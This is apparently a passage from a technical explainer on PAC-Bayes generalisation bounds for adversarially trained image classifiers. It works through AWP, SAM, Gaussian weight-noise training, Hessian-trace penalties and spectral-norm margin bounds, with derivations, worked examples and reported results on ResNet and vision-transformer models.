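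$$P\big(\|u\| > \sigma(\sqrt d+\sqrt{\ln n})\big) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the ball has radius r = σ(√d + √ln n), the noise falls outside it with probability at most 1/√n. The loss there is at most 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)] \le \max_{\|v\|\le r}\hat R(w+v) + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 50,000 images, the extra term is only 0.0045. The radius barely changes either, because √ln n is 3.3, which is small compared with √d, about 3,317 for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights. But the repair ties the noise scale to the radius, at σ ≈ r/√d. A perturbation as small as AWP's therefore leaves very little noise per weight, which makes the penalty enormous.

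AWP limits the perturbation of each layer separately, and the same argument works layer by layer. Layers with few weights need somewhat smaller noise, though, because the length of the noise vector varies more in those layers.

A gap remains because AWP's single gradient step may not reach the true maximum, and the inequality does not guarantee that the loss it reaches exceeds the average. In practice it probably does, but this has to be tested empirically.

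### The prior cannot depend on the trained weights

Setting σ = α‖w‖ also makes the prior N(0, σ²I) depend on the length of the trained weight vector, and therefore on the training data, which the proof doesn't allow. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about their own choice of prior.

The standard solution is to list candidate priors in advance. The developer applies the theorem to each candidate with a smaller failure probability, then uses whichever candidate suits the trained network best. By the union bound, the chance that any of the guarantees fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. Foret and colleagues give the j-th candidate a failure probability of 6τ/(π²j²), and these add up to τ over an infinite list. For the ResNet-18, the list adds at most about 35 to the KL divergence. This is divided by twice the number of images, so its effect is negligible.

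The list also makes a better prior available, because the prior no longer has to have the same scale as the noise. If its standard deviation is σ_P, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac12\left[\frac{d\sigma^2+\|w\|^2}{\sigma_P^2} - d + d\ln\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

This is smallest when σ_P² = σ² + ‖w‖²/d, where it equals

$$\frac d2\ln\left(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{d\sigma^2}\right).$$

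The candidates are close enough together for one of them to come within ½ of this minimum. Combining it with the bound on the noise length gives the theorem behind SAM, written here for the robust loss:

$$R(w) \le \max_{\|v\|\le r}\hat R(w+v) + \sqrt{\frac{d\ln\left(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{r^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln n}{d}}\Big)^2\right)+4\ln\frac n\tau+8\ln(6n+3d)}{n-1}}.$$

The left-hand side is the loss of the network without noise, so the bound requires assuming that adding noise doesn't lower the loss on new data. Foret and colleagues fix r in advance, whereas AWP's limit depends on the weights. A list of priors that doesn't depend on r can handle this while loosening the bound by a similar amount.

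The penalty in this theorem grows with ‖w‖²/r². Its form depends heavily on the details of the proof, so Foret and colleagues replaced it with the weight decay term λ‖w‖² in SAM's objective. AWP uses the relative limit r = γ‖w‖, so ‖w‖²/r² is the constant 1/γ² and the penalty is again the same for every network.

### The bound for a ResNet-18

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000, and a typical AWP setting is γ = 0.005. If the noise is to fit inside a ball of radius γ‖w‖, then σ ≈ γ‖w‖/√d, and so α ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. With the prior at the same scale as the noise, the KL divergence is

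$$\frac{1}{2\alpha^2} = \frac{d}{2\gamma^2} = \frac{11{,}000{,}000}{2\times 0.005^2} = 2.2\times10^{11}.$$

Using a separate noise scale for each layer gives the same total, because a layer with d_l weights contributes d_l/(2γ²). The resulting penalty is about 1,480. A robust error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous and would hold even for a network that had learned nothing. Getting the penalty below 1 would take more than 110 billion training images.

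The better prior helps a great deal, but not nearly enough:

| Version of the bound | KL divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and noise at the same scale, with the constant from Neyshabur and colleagues | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | about 8,400 |
| Prior and noise at the same scale, McAllester's theorem as above | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | about 1,480 |
| Best prior scale, bound on the average loss | 5.8 × 10⁷ | about 24 |
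| Best prior scale, final theorem of Foret and colleagues | 5.8 × 10⁷ | about 48 |

These figures omit the logarithmic terms, which are too small to matter. The final theorem has twice the penalty of the version before it because Foret and colleagues loosen the square root to absorb the extra 1/√n.

The misprint in the AWP paper, 1/(2α), would greatly understate the penalty, giving a KL divergence of about 330,000 and a penalty of only 1.8. Confusing α with γ would be even more misleading, because setting α = 0.005 gives a KL divergence of 20,000 and a penalty of 0.45, which looks informative. But α sets the noise in each weight, so the noise vector would be about 17 times as long as the weight vector and would leave almost nothing of the trained network.

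No choice of noise scale avoids this conflict. For this network and dataset, the penalty falls below 1 only when the noise vector is more than about seven times as long as the weight vector. In their proof, Foret and colleagues treat shorter radii as a trivial case because the right-hand side of the bound then exceeds 1. AWP's radius would have to be roughly 1,500 times longer to fall outside that case.

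The bound is vacuous because the network has 220 weights for every training image, and each weight adds to the KL divergence. The attack on the inputs doesn't contribute, as ε appears nowhere in the calculation. Other bounds for robust networks are also too large to be informative. Xiao and colleagues report bounds above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, and describe the size of such bounds as an open problem for ordinary training as well. Some PAC-Bayes bounds are informative, including those Viallard and colleagues obtained for their majority votes and one that Xiao and colleagues cite for networks that keep their weights random when in use.

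### What worst-case training does to the bound

A vacuous bound could still be useful for choosing between networks. With γ fixed, the penalty is the same for all of them, so the network with the lowest noisy training loss also has the smallest bound. Wu, Xia and Wang rely on this when they treat the penalty as a constant. But the constant is part of the guarantee however large it is, so their claim that average sharpness bounds the robust generalisation gap does not follow. A smaller upper bound on one network's loss also does not show that its actual loss is lower.

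Even as a guide, the bound supports AWP only indirectly. The repaired argument is a chain of two inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)] \le \mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)]+\text{penalty} \le \max_{\|v\|\le r}\hat R(w+v)+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\text{penalty}.$$

The PAC-Bayes bound is the middle expression. AWP minimises the expression on the right, which is a looser upper bound, and lowering that expression can raise the PAC-Bayes bound.

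Worst-case and average sharpness can rank minima differently. Suppose the loss is 0.2 + 4w₁² + w₂² around one minimum and 0.2 + 3w₁² + 3w₂² around another. With r = 0.1 and noise of matching length, the first minimum has a worst-case sharpness of 0.04 and an average sharpness of 0.025, while both are 0.03 at the second. The second minimum is therefore better by the worst-case training criterion, because its steepest direction is less steep, but the first is better by the PAC-Bayes bound, because its total curvature is smaller.

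Worst-case training still puts an upper limit on the average sharpness. If no perturbation in the ball raises the robust error by more than 0.03, the average sharpness is at most 0.03 + 1/√n. But the PAC-Bayes bound falls only if the sum of the training loss and the average sharpness falls. AWP tends to raise the training loss, so it has to lower the average sharpness by more than that increase.

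Xu and Zhang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without AWP and estimated up to 20 of the largest Hessian eigenvalues after each epoch. Without AWP, the top eigenvalues grew about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, when robust overfitting sets in. AWP suppressed this growth, but the training loss stayed high, and they suggest that AWP may penalise curvature too strongly. Average sharpness under equal noise in every weight depends on the curvature in all 11 million directions, so we cannot tell from 20 eigenvalues how much AWP reduces it.

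## Gaussian weight noise as a way to minimise the bound

The data term of the PAC-Bayes bound is an average, so a developer can minimise it directly, without searching for a worst case. With the posterior N(w, σ²I), this term is the expected robust training loss under Gaussian weight noise:

$$F_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\hat R(w+u)\big].$$

If σ is fixed, the rest of the bound depends on the weights only through ‖w‖², which weight decay can control.

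### One noise sample per step

Computing F_σ exactly would mean attacking the training set under every possible noise vector. Gradient descent can make do with an estimate that is right on average. The distribution of u doesn't depend on w, so the gradient can move inside the expectation:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla \hat R(w+u)\big].$$

A single draw of u therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The estimate is also unbiased on a random batch of images, because F_σ is an average over images too. AWP's maximum lacks this property because the worst perturbation is fitted to each batch, so the batch maxima are on average at least as high as the maximum for the whole training set.

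Moving the gradient inside the expectation requires a continuous loss. Cross-entropy works, but the 0–1 loss doesn't, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Noise training therefore minimises the bound using cross-entropy in place of the error rate, a substitution that adversarial training already makes.

The gradient from a single noise draw can be far from the average. For small noise, the gradient at w + u is about g + Hu, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian at w, and the Hu term is sampling error. On the two-weight loss 0.2 + 4w₁² + w₂², the gradient at (0.1, 0.1) is (0.8, 0.2), and the noisy gradient is (0.8 + 8u₁, 0.2 + 2u₂). With σ ≈ 0.071, the first component has a standard deviation of 0.57, about 70% of its mean. Averaging the gradients for u and −u cancels the Hu term, but it requires attacking the images twice.

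Unlike with AWP, the images in a batch can either share one noise vector or each have their own without changing the expected loss. In the earlier example with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², separate worst-case perturbations raised the average loss to 1.21, while Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 gives an expected average of 1.01 whether it is shared or separate. Separate draws give a less noisy gradient but take far more memory.

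### The training algorithm

Each step draws the noise, attacks the noisy network, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

```
for each batch of m images:
    # draw one noise vector for the whole batch
    for each layer l:
        u[l] = sigma[l] * (vector of standard normal numbers)

    # attack the inputs of the noisy network
    for each image i:
        x'[i] = x[i] + random start inside the epsilon-ball
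        repeat 10 times:
            x'[i] = clip(x'[i] + eta1 * sign(input gradient of loss i at w + u))

    # update the original weights
    h = weight gradient of the mean loss on x', at w + u
    w = w - eta3 * h
```

This takes eleven gradient computations, the same as plain adversarial training and one fewer than AWP. Setting σ_l = γ‖w_l‖/√d_l, where d_l is the number of weights in layer l, makes the noise in each layer about as long as AWP's perturbation. Because σ_l depends on the weights, the exact gradient has an extra term, which the algorithm ignores by treating σ_l as a constant.

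The order of the steps matters because an attack chosen for w can't do better against the noisy network at w + u than the best attack on that network. If a developer attacks the network at w and reuses the resulting images at w + u, as AWP's default algorithm does, training minimises a quantity that can be smaller than the bound's data term.

Reusing an attack computed before the noise is added can hide the entire increase in robust loss. Suppose a model with one weight w has loss 2wδ − δ² under an attack δ. The strongest attack is δ = w, so the robust loss is w², which has its minimum at w = 0. Adding noise u to the weight at this minimum raises the robust loss to u², or σ² on average. But if the attack stays at δ = 0, the strongest choice for w = 0, the loss is zero whatever the noise, and the robust loss looks flat.

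Reusing the attack is less of a problem for AWP. Most of the rise in loss under a worst-case perturbation comes from the slope, and by Danskin's theorem a fixed attack gives the correct slope. Under Gaussian noise, the slope's contribution averages to zero, leaving only the curvature, which a fixed attack gets wrong. Attacking at w + u also takes no extra computation with Gaussian noise, because the noise doesn't depend on the attacked images.

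### The trace expansion

In the second-order approximation of the loss, the slope terms cancel on average, which leaves the curvature terms ½Hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ. The product uᵢuⱼ has expectation σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

$$F_\sigma(w) \approx \hat R(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

If each layer l has its own noise scale σ_l, the last term becomes the sum over layers of ½σ_l²tr(H_l), where H_l is the block of the Hessian for layer l.

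Differentiating the expansion gives the average direction of a noisy training step:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(w) \approx g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Noise therefore pulls the weights towards flatter regions only where the curvature varies. The toy loss has the same Hessian everywhere, so the average noisy gradient at (0.1, 0.1) equals the ordinary gradient, (0.8, 0.2). AWP's gradient there was (1.58, 0.25), because the worst-case perturbation depends on the curvature even when the curvature is constant.

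The third-order terms also cancel by symmetry, so for a smooth loss the expansion's error is of order σ⁴. This error can still be large even when σ is small for each weight, because the fourth-order term sums over all pairs of weights, and a ResNet-18 has about 10¹⁴ pairs.

### Kinks in the robust loss

The robust loss is also not smooth. Take a classifier with one weight that scores an input as wx, and let the loss on a positive example be −wx. An attacker who can shift x by up to ε turns this into

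$$-wx + \varepsilon|w|,$$

because the best direction of attack flips when w changes sign. The slope is constant on each side of w = 0, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The trace formula then predicts that noise leaves the average loss unchanged. In fact, at w = 0 the average rises by εσ√(2/π), or about 0.8εσ. The rise is proportional to σ, not σ², so for small noise it is much larger than any curvature term.

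Real networks have many kinks, and training may lead towards them, since the lowest point of a maximum of several functions often lies where two of the functions are equal. Xu and Zhang argue that the Hessian of the robust loss exists for almost all weights, but the expansion can still be inaccurate, because noise can carry the weights across a kink even when they don't start on one. Their bound includes a remainder term that covers this error, though they leave it out of their measurements. They also estimate the Hessian with the attack held fixed, which omits the curvature in the 2wδ − δ² example.

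Sampled noise avoids both problems because it uses the actual loss at w + u and only first derivatives. The trace helps explain what noise training does, but the algorithm doesn't depend on it.

### The linear form of the bound

McAllester's theorem puts the KL divergence under a square root, which makes the bound awkward to minimise. Another version of the bound has no square root. For losses between 0 and 1 and any constant β > 0 chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − τ every posterior satisfies

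$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat R(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{8n} + \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{\beta}.$$

The proof uses the same steps as before. It sets φ = β(R − R̂) in the inequality that leads from the prior to the posterior, then uses Hoeffding's lemma to bound the average of e^φ over training sets by e^{β²/(8n)}.

Even with the best β, about √(8n·KL), the linear form's penalty is √(KL/(2n)), almost the same as in McAllester's theorem. The linear form therefore isn't a tighter guarantee, and the bound for a ResNet-18 is still vacuous.

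Its advantage is that the terms simply add up. If the prior and the noise have the same scale, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), and the part of the bound that depends on the weights is

$$F_\sigma(w) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}.$$

This is the noise objective plus ordinary weight decay with a constant coefficient. A developer who samples noise and applies this weight decay minimises the bound, except that cross-entropy replaces the loss used in the bound.

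That coefficient is too large to use in practice when the noise is as small as AWP's perturbations. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.005 and β = n, the weight-decay term would be about 4.4 million at the trained weights, compared with a typical cross-entropy loss of around 1. Minimising the sum would shrink the weights to almost zero. Developers use much weaker weight decay, so the bound motivates the form of the objective but not its settings.

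### From noise to a trace penalty

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, minimise the linear bound without sampling noise. They argue that AWP is only loosely connected to the bound. Their main theorem replaces the search over posteriors with a search over weights:

$$\min_w\ \Big\{\hat R(w) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_P^2} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\Big\},$$

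plus a constant and an error of order σ_P⁴, where σ_P is the standard deviation of the prior.

The proof, which Wang and colleagues give in an appendix, lets each weight have its own noise variance sᵢ². After the second-order expansion, the terms that involve sᵢ² are

$$\frac12 s_i^2H_{ii} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big(\frac{s_i^2}{\sigma_P^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_i^2}{\sigma_P^2}\Big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best variance:

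$$s_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{1+\beta\sigma_P^2H_{ii}}.$$

The noise variance equals the prior's for weights with little curvature and falls as curvature increases. Substituting this variance back leaves a term ln(1 + xᵢ)/(2β) for each weight, where xᵢ = βσ_P²Hᵢᵢ. The last step replaces ln(1 + xᵢ) with xᵢ, which turns the sum over all weights into the trace penalty.

This replacement loses all the benefit of optimising the variances, because setting every variance to σ_P² from the start produces the same objective. The logarithm is never larger than xᵢ, so the result is still an upper bound on the optimised expression, though it can be loose. A weight with xᵢ = 100 contributes 4.6 with the logarithm and 100 without it. The trace penalty therefore penalises steep directions much more than the objective under the best Gaussian posterior does.

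The error term is also a concern. Wang and colleagues set σ_P² to 1/d_in, the variance of the initial weights in a layer with d_in inputs, and conclude that the error is of order 1/d_in². But noise with that variance is as large as the initial weights, so it isn't a small perturbation, and there is no obvious reason for the expansion to hold that far from w.

### The top-layer formula

Large networks have too many weights for anyone to compute the full Hessian. Its trace can be estimated from random directions, but Wang and colleagues found the estimates too noisy for training. Sampled weight noise also relies on random directions, so it may have the same problem.

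They instead penalise only the trace for the last layer, which has an exact formula. Let z be the vector of features that enters this layer when the network receives the attacked image x′, and let p_k be the probability that the network gives to class k. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight from feature j to class k is z_j(p_k − y_k), where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Differentiating again gives z_j²p_k(1 − p_k), and summing over all features and classes gives

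$$\mathrm{tr}(H_{\text{top}}) = \|z\|^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

The calculation holds the attacked image fixed. For TRADES, the penalty is the value for the clean image plus a weighted value for the attacked image.

The sum over classes is 0.9 when the network spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, and about 0.02 when it gives one class 99%. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shortening the feature vector or by making predictions more confident. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so confident mistakes also lower the penalty. Wang and colleagues caution that a strong penalty early in training may lead to a flat region with a high loss, and increasing the penalty gradually helped on ImageNet.

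Wang and colleagues offer two reasons to expect that penalising one layer flattens the whole network. The first is an experiment with a three-layer network on 500 points from the Two Moons toy dataset. After about 60 epochs, the top-layer penalty had reduced the full trace nearly as much as a penalty on all layers. The spread of the eigenvalues also shrank, so the trace didn't fall just because some curvatures had become strongly negative. The second is a theorem for feed-forward ReLU networks, which bounds the curvature in each layer by the curvature in the layer above it times a squared norm of the weights between them. These factors multiply through the network, so this bound can become very loose. The theorem also doesn't cover attention layers, which are part of the vision transformers used in the main experiments.

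### Results with vision transformers

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. All their networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection. The main result is for ViT-L16, a 24-layer vision transformer, on ImageNet. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, half the usual limit on CIFAR-10. They evaluated with AutoAttack but list only two gradient-based attacks, so the full set of four might give slightly lower scores.

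They compared the trace penalty with weight averaging, AWP and S2O. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022) introduced S2O in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*. It also draws on a PAC-Bayes bound, and penalises statistical correlations between the weights.

| Regulariser on ViT-L16 | Adversarial training, robust | Adversarial training, clean | TRADES, robust | TRADES, clean |
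|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 75.4% | 40.9% | 77.8% |
| Weight averaging | 44.3% | 75.2% | 44.5% | 72.7% |
| S2O | 46.2% | 75.4% | 43.6% | 73.7% |
| AWP | 44.0% | 74.5% | 43.2% | 68.5% |
| Trace penalty | 48.8% | 75.8% | 48.9% | 70.1% |

The best result, 48.9%, was a record at the time and 2.7 points above the best baseline, S2O with adversarial training. The 48.8% from adversarial training is more impressive, because its clean accuracy was almost six points higher. Wang and colleagues count differences of at least 0.4 points on ImageNet as significant.

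The gain was smaller in some other settings. When the attack was instead limited to a δ with Euclidean length below 3, the best ViT-L16 with the trace penalty reached 47.3%, only 0.9 points above S2O. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the training data included a million synthetic images, most methods were within a point or two of each other. AWP scored highest for ViT-L16 on CIFAR-10, with 62.4% against 61.7% for the trace penalty.

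The tuning also favoured the trace penalty. Wang and colleagues tried seven strengths and three schedules for it, but only five perturbation sizes for AWP, and they didn't tune S2O or weight averaging. On ImageNet, they chose the smallest size they tried for AWP, γ = 0.0001, so a smaller one might have worked better.

The bound was only a rough guide to the strength of the penalty. ViT-L16 has 1,024 features in its last layer, so setting σ_P² to 1/1,024 gives a coefficient of about 0.0005, which was also the best value in the headline setting. For the smaller ViT-B16, with 768 features, the same rule gives 0.00065, but tuning selected 0.0001 or less.

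The trace penalty barely slowed training, from 5.5 to 5.2 images per second on each chip, and used almost no extra memory. AWP reduced the speed to 3.7 images per second and used about a third more memory. This is a much larger slowdown than the roughly 8% that Wu, Xia and Wang measured, so how much time replacing AWP could save depends heavily on the network and the implementation.

None of these experiments used sampled Gaussian noise. The trace penalty acts directly on one layer, holds the attack fixed and changes both the features and the confidence of the predictions. Its success is therefore weak evidence that adding noise to all the weights would work as well.

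### The best noise scale

The bound also determines how much noise to use. More noise raises the curvature term but lowers the penalty on the norm. Write T for the trace, and suppose that it is positive. With the prior and the noise at the same scale, the terms of the linear bound that depend on σ are

$$\frac{\sigma^2T}{2} + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

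$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{\beta T}},$$

at which point the two terms are equal and their sum is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2\,T}{\beta}}.$$

The best σ depends on the trained weights, so a strict proof again needs a list of candidate scales. Giving the prior its own scale changes the formula, but the optimum still depends on the weights only through the product ‖w‖²T.

This product explains why neither a small norm nor a small trace means much alone. Rescaling can trade one for the other, as with the network w₂·ReLU(w₁x). The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function, yet √(‖w‖²T) is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Choosing the best noise scale for each layer separately removes the discrepancy. The sum then becomes

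$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\beta}\sum_l \|w_l\|\sqrt{T_l},$$

where T_l is the trace for layer l. For both pairs of weights, the sum over layers is 1 + 1 = 2. If a layer's weights grow tenfold, its trace falls by a factor of 100 and its best σ_l grows tenfold, so the bound itself leads to noise that scales with the weights.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Xu and Zhang proposed the Weight-Curvature Index as a measure of how well robustness generalises. It combines the same two quantities, the norms of the weight matrices and the trace of the Hessian. The calculation above shows why a PAC-Bayes bound leads to a measure of this kind.

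The main text of the 2026 version no longer uses the index. Xu and Zhang now let the training process determine the posterior instead of choosing the noise to minimise the bound. Even without added noise, random batches make the weights fluctuate with covariance matrix Σ. The curvature term becomes ½tr(HΣ), which equals ½σ²tr(H) when the noise is independent across weights and has the same variance σ² in each.

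To calculate Σ, they model training as gradient descent with momentum on a quadratic loss, and assume that the gradient noise has the same principal directions as the Hessian. Let η be the learning rate, κ the momentum, λᵢ the curvature in direction i and cᵢ the variance of the gradient noise there. Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance sᵢ² satisfies

$$\lambda_i s_i^2 = \frac{\eta\,c_i}{(1-\kappa)\Big(2-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\Big)}.$$

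When ηλᵢ is small, the right-hand side barely depends on the curvature, because the weights fluctuate less in steep directions. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, the contribution λᵢσ² grows with the curvature. The formula also requires λᵢ to stay below 2(1 + κ)/η. With κ = 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 3,800 at 0.001, so lowering the learning rate allows training to enter much sharper regions.

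Xu and Zhang use this to explain robust overfitting. When the learning rate drops tenfold, the fluctuations shrink and the curvature term falls sharply as test robustness improves. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the term then rose again because the top eigenvalues grew and the variance of the gradient noise doubled, and test robustness declined over the same period. AWP also limited the growth in gradient noise. The timing alone does not prove that curvature causes the overfitting.

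## From a noisy network to the deployed one

Two approaches turn the PAC-Bayes bound on noisy networks into a guarantee for the single deployed network. The first, used by Foret and colleagues, assumes that weight noise doesn't lower the loss on new data, and it keeps average sharpness in the bound. The second uses a lemma about margins, which doesn't need that assumption but replaces sharpness with the norms of the weight matrices.

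### Assuming that noise does not help

The theorem behind SAM requires that, on the data distribution,

$$R(w) \le \mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)].$$

Foret and colleagues use this assumption only in the last step of their proof, to replace the noisy network's loss with the deployed network's. They expect it to hold at the end of training, though not for every w.

For small noise and a smooth loss, the right-hand side exceeds the left by about ½σ²tr(H), where H is now the Hessian of R instead of R̂. The assumption therefore holds if tr(H), the sum of the curvatures of the loss on new data, is positive, even if the weights aren't at a minimum of R. This is plausible for a trained network because training tends to reach weights where the training loss curves upwards, and the loss surface for new data is similar. The assumption is also compatible with robust overfitting. An overfitted network may have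 better weights nearby in a few directions, but the assumption fails only if random noise lowers the loss on average.

The assumption can fail when training minimises a different loss from the one in the bound. Take a classifier with one weight that predicts the sign of wx. In 80% of examples x = 1 and the label is positive, and in the other 20% x = 10 and the label is negative. Training on unlimited data with cross-entropy gives w ≈ −0.13, because the rare examples have larger inputs and therefore more influence on the weight. The trained classifier labels every example negative, so it is wrong on 80% of them. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.13 makes the weight positive in about 16% of draws, and in those draws the error falls to 20%. The average error with noise is about 70%, ten points lower than without it.

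An attacker who can shift x by only 0.1 can't change any of these predictions, so the robust error falls in the same way. The cross-entropy never falls on average in this model, because it is convex in w. But the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, so the assumption has to hold for that loss.

The noise scales also don't match. Foret and colleagues state the assumption for noise whose scale in each weight equals the radius r, but the end of their proof uses σ ≈ r/√d, which is about 3,300 times smaller for a ResNet-18. The assumption can hold at one scale but not at the other.

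A developer can test the assumption by comparing the loss on held-out images with and without noise. But those images also give a direct estimate of R(w), which is far more informative than the vacuous bound.

### The margin lemma

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2018) avoids the assumption. Xiao and colleagues restate its argument and extend it to robust loss.

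A network's margin on an example is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network misclassifies the example if the margin is zero or negative. For a threshold θ ≥ 0, let L_θ(w) be the share of new examples with a margin of at most θ, and let L̂_θ(w) be the share of training examples with such a margin. L₀(w) is the ordinary error rate on new examples.

Suppose that, for at least half of all noise draws, every output changes by less than θ/4 on every possible input. The lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − τ,

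$$L_0(w) \le \hat L_\theta(w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\tau)}{n-1}}.$$

Both error terms now refer to the network without noise. The price is that the training term also counts correct predictions with small margins.

The proof discards the noise draws that change some output too much and applies the PAC-Bayes theorem to the rest, in which the difference between any two scores changes by less than θ/2. For example, with θ = 2, scores of 5 and 3 can move at worst to 4.5 and 3.5, which leaves a margin of 1.

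This limit works in both directions. If the fixed network misclassifies a new example, the noisy network's margin there is below θ/2. If the noisy network has a margin of at most θ/2 on a training example, the fixed network's margin is at most θ. Writing w̃ for the noisy weights, we get

$$L_0(w) \le L_{\theta/2}(\tilde w) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat L_{\theta/2}(\tilde w) \le \hat L_\theta(w).$$

The PAC-Bayes theorem connects the two inequalities by bounding the average of L_{θ/2}(w̃) in terms of its training counterpart. Discarding up to half of the draws changes the posterior, but its KL divergence from the prior is at most 2(KL(Q‖P) + 1), which is why the lemma has larger constants.

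### From noise to spectral norms

The lemma applies to any model, so we still need to find how much noise a particular network can tolerate. That amount depends on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, ‖W_l‖₂, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

Consider a ReLU network with L layers, at most h units in each, and inputs of length at most B. A change U_l in one layer's weights first alters that layer's output, and the later layers can then amplify the alteration. As long as each ‖U_l‖₂ is at most ‖W_l‖₂/L, the total change in the network's output satisfies

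$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\| \le eB\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}.$$

The factor e comes from (1 + 1/L)^L, which accounts for the interaction between changes in different layers. For Gaussian noise, the spectral norms of all the U_l stay below σ√(2h ln(4Lh)) in at least half of the draws. Setting the right-hand side to θ/4 gives the largest noise scale the lemma allows.

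To simplify the calculation, the proof rescales the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm, ν. The allowed σ is then proportional to

$$\frac{\theta}{BL\,\nu^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}}.$$

Since σ depends on the trained weights through ν, the proof again uses a list of candidate values fixed in advance. Substituting σ into the KL divergence, ‖w‖²/(2σ²), gives a bound of the form

$$L_0(w) \le \hat L_\theta(w) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Ln/\tau)}{\theta^2n}}\right),$$

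where

$$\Phi(w) = \prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2^2\ \sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}.$$

Here ‖W_l‖_F is the Euclidean length of the layer's weights written as one vector, and Φ is the spectral complexity of the network. Φ is extremely sensitive to depth because it contains a product of the layers' squared spectral norms. For ten layers, this product is about a million if each spectral norm is 2, but only 1 if each is 1.

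The bound handles rescaling correctly. Moving a factor from one layer to the next leaves Φ unchanged. Multiplying just one layer by 10 makes Φ 100 times larger and every margin 10 times larger, so Φ/θ² stays the same if θ grows with the margins.

The bound no longer contains average sharpness. The noise now appears only in the proof, which keeps it too small to affect the margins significantly. This version therefore gives a reason to seek large margins and small spectral norms, but no direct reason to minimise the loss under random or worst-case weight perturbations.

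### When the worst input moves

Changing the weights can also change which attacked version of an image is worst. Suppose the correct class and its rival score 5 and 4 on one attacked version, and 2 and 1 on another. Both margins are 1, so a tiny change in the weights can determine which version is worse. Both scores at the worst input can then jump by 3, even though the worst-case margin hardly changes. It may therefore be impossible to limit the change in the outputs, as the original lemma requires.

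Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, dealt with this by analysing particular attacks and restricting the loss. For a one-step attack along the input gradient, they assumed that the gradient has length at least κ everywhere near the data. Without this lower bound, a small change in the weights can reverse a gradient that is close to zero, which also reverses the attack. As Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in *S2O*, it also requires smooth activation functions and layers whose spectral norms don't differ too much.

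The resulting bound multiplies the spectral complexity by (1 + C)², where

$$C = \frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\left(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2\right)\sum_{l=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_2.$$

For ten layers of spectral norm 2, C is about 2.1 million times ε/κ. C also tends to infinity as κ approaches zero, which is a serious problem with cross-entropy because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct class. The guarantee also covers only the chosen attack, so a stronger one could still succeed.

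Xiao and colleagues remove these assumptions by bounding the change in the worst-case margin instead of the change in the outputs. For any two classes, the difference between their scores is a single number, and the attacker looks for its minimum over the allowed inputs. By comparing worst inputs, Xiao and colleagues extend the ordinary perturbation bound to this minimum, with B + ε in place of B because the attack can increase the input's norm.

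They then adapt the margin lemma so that it requires only the worst-case score differences to change by less than θ/2. Let R₀(w) be the robust error rate, and R̂_θ(w) the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is at most θ. For attacks of Euclidean length at most ε, their bound is

$$R_0(w) \le \hat R_\theta(w) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Ln/\tau)}{\theta^2n}}\right).$$

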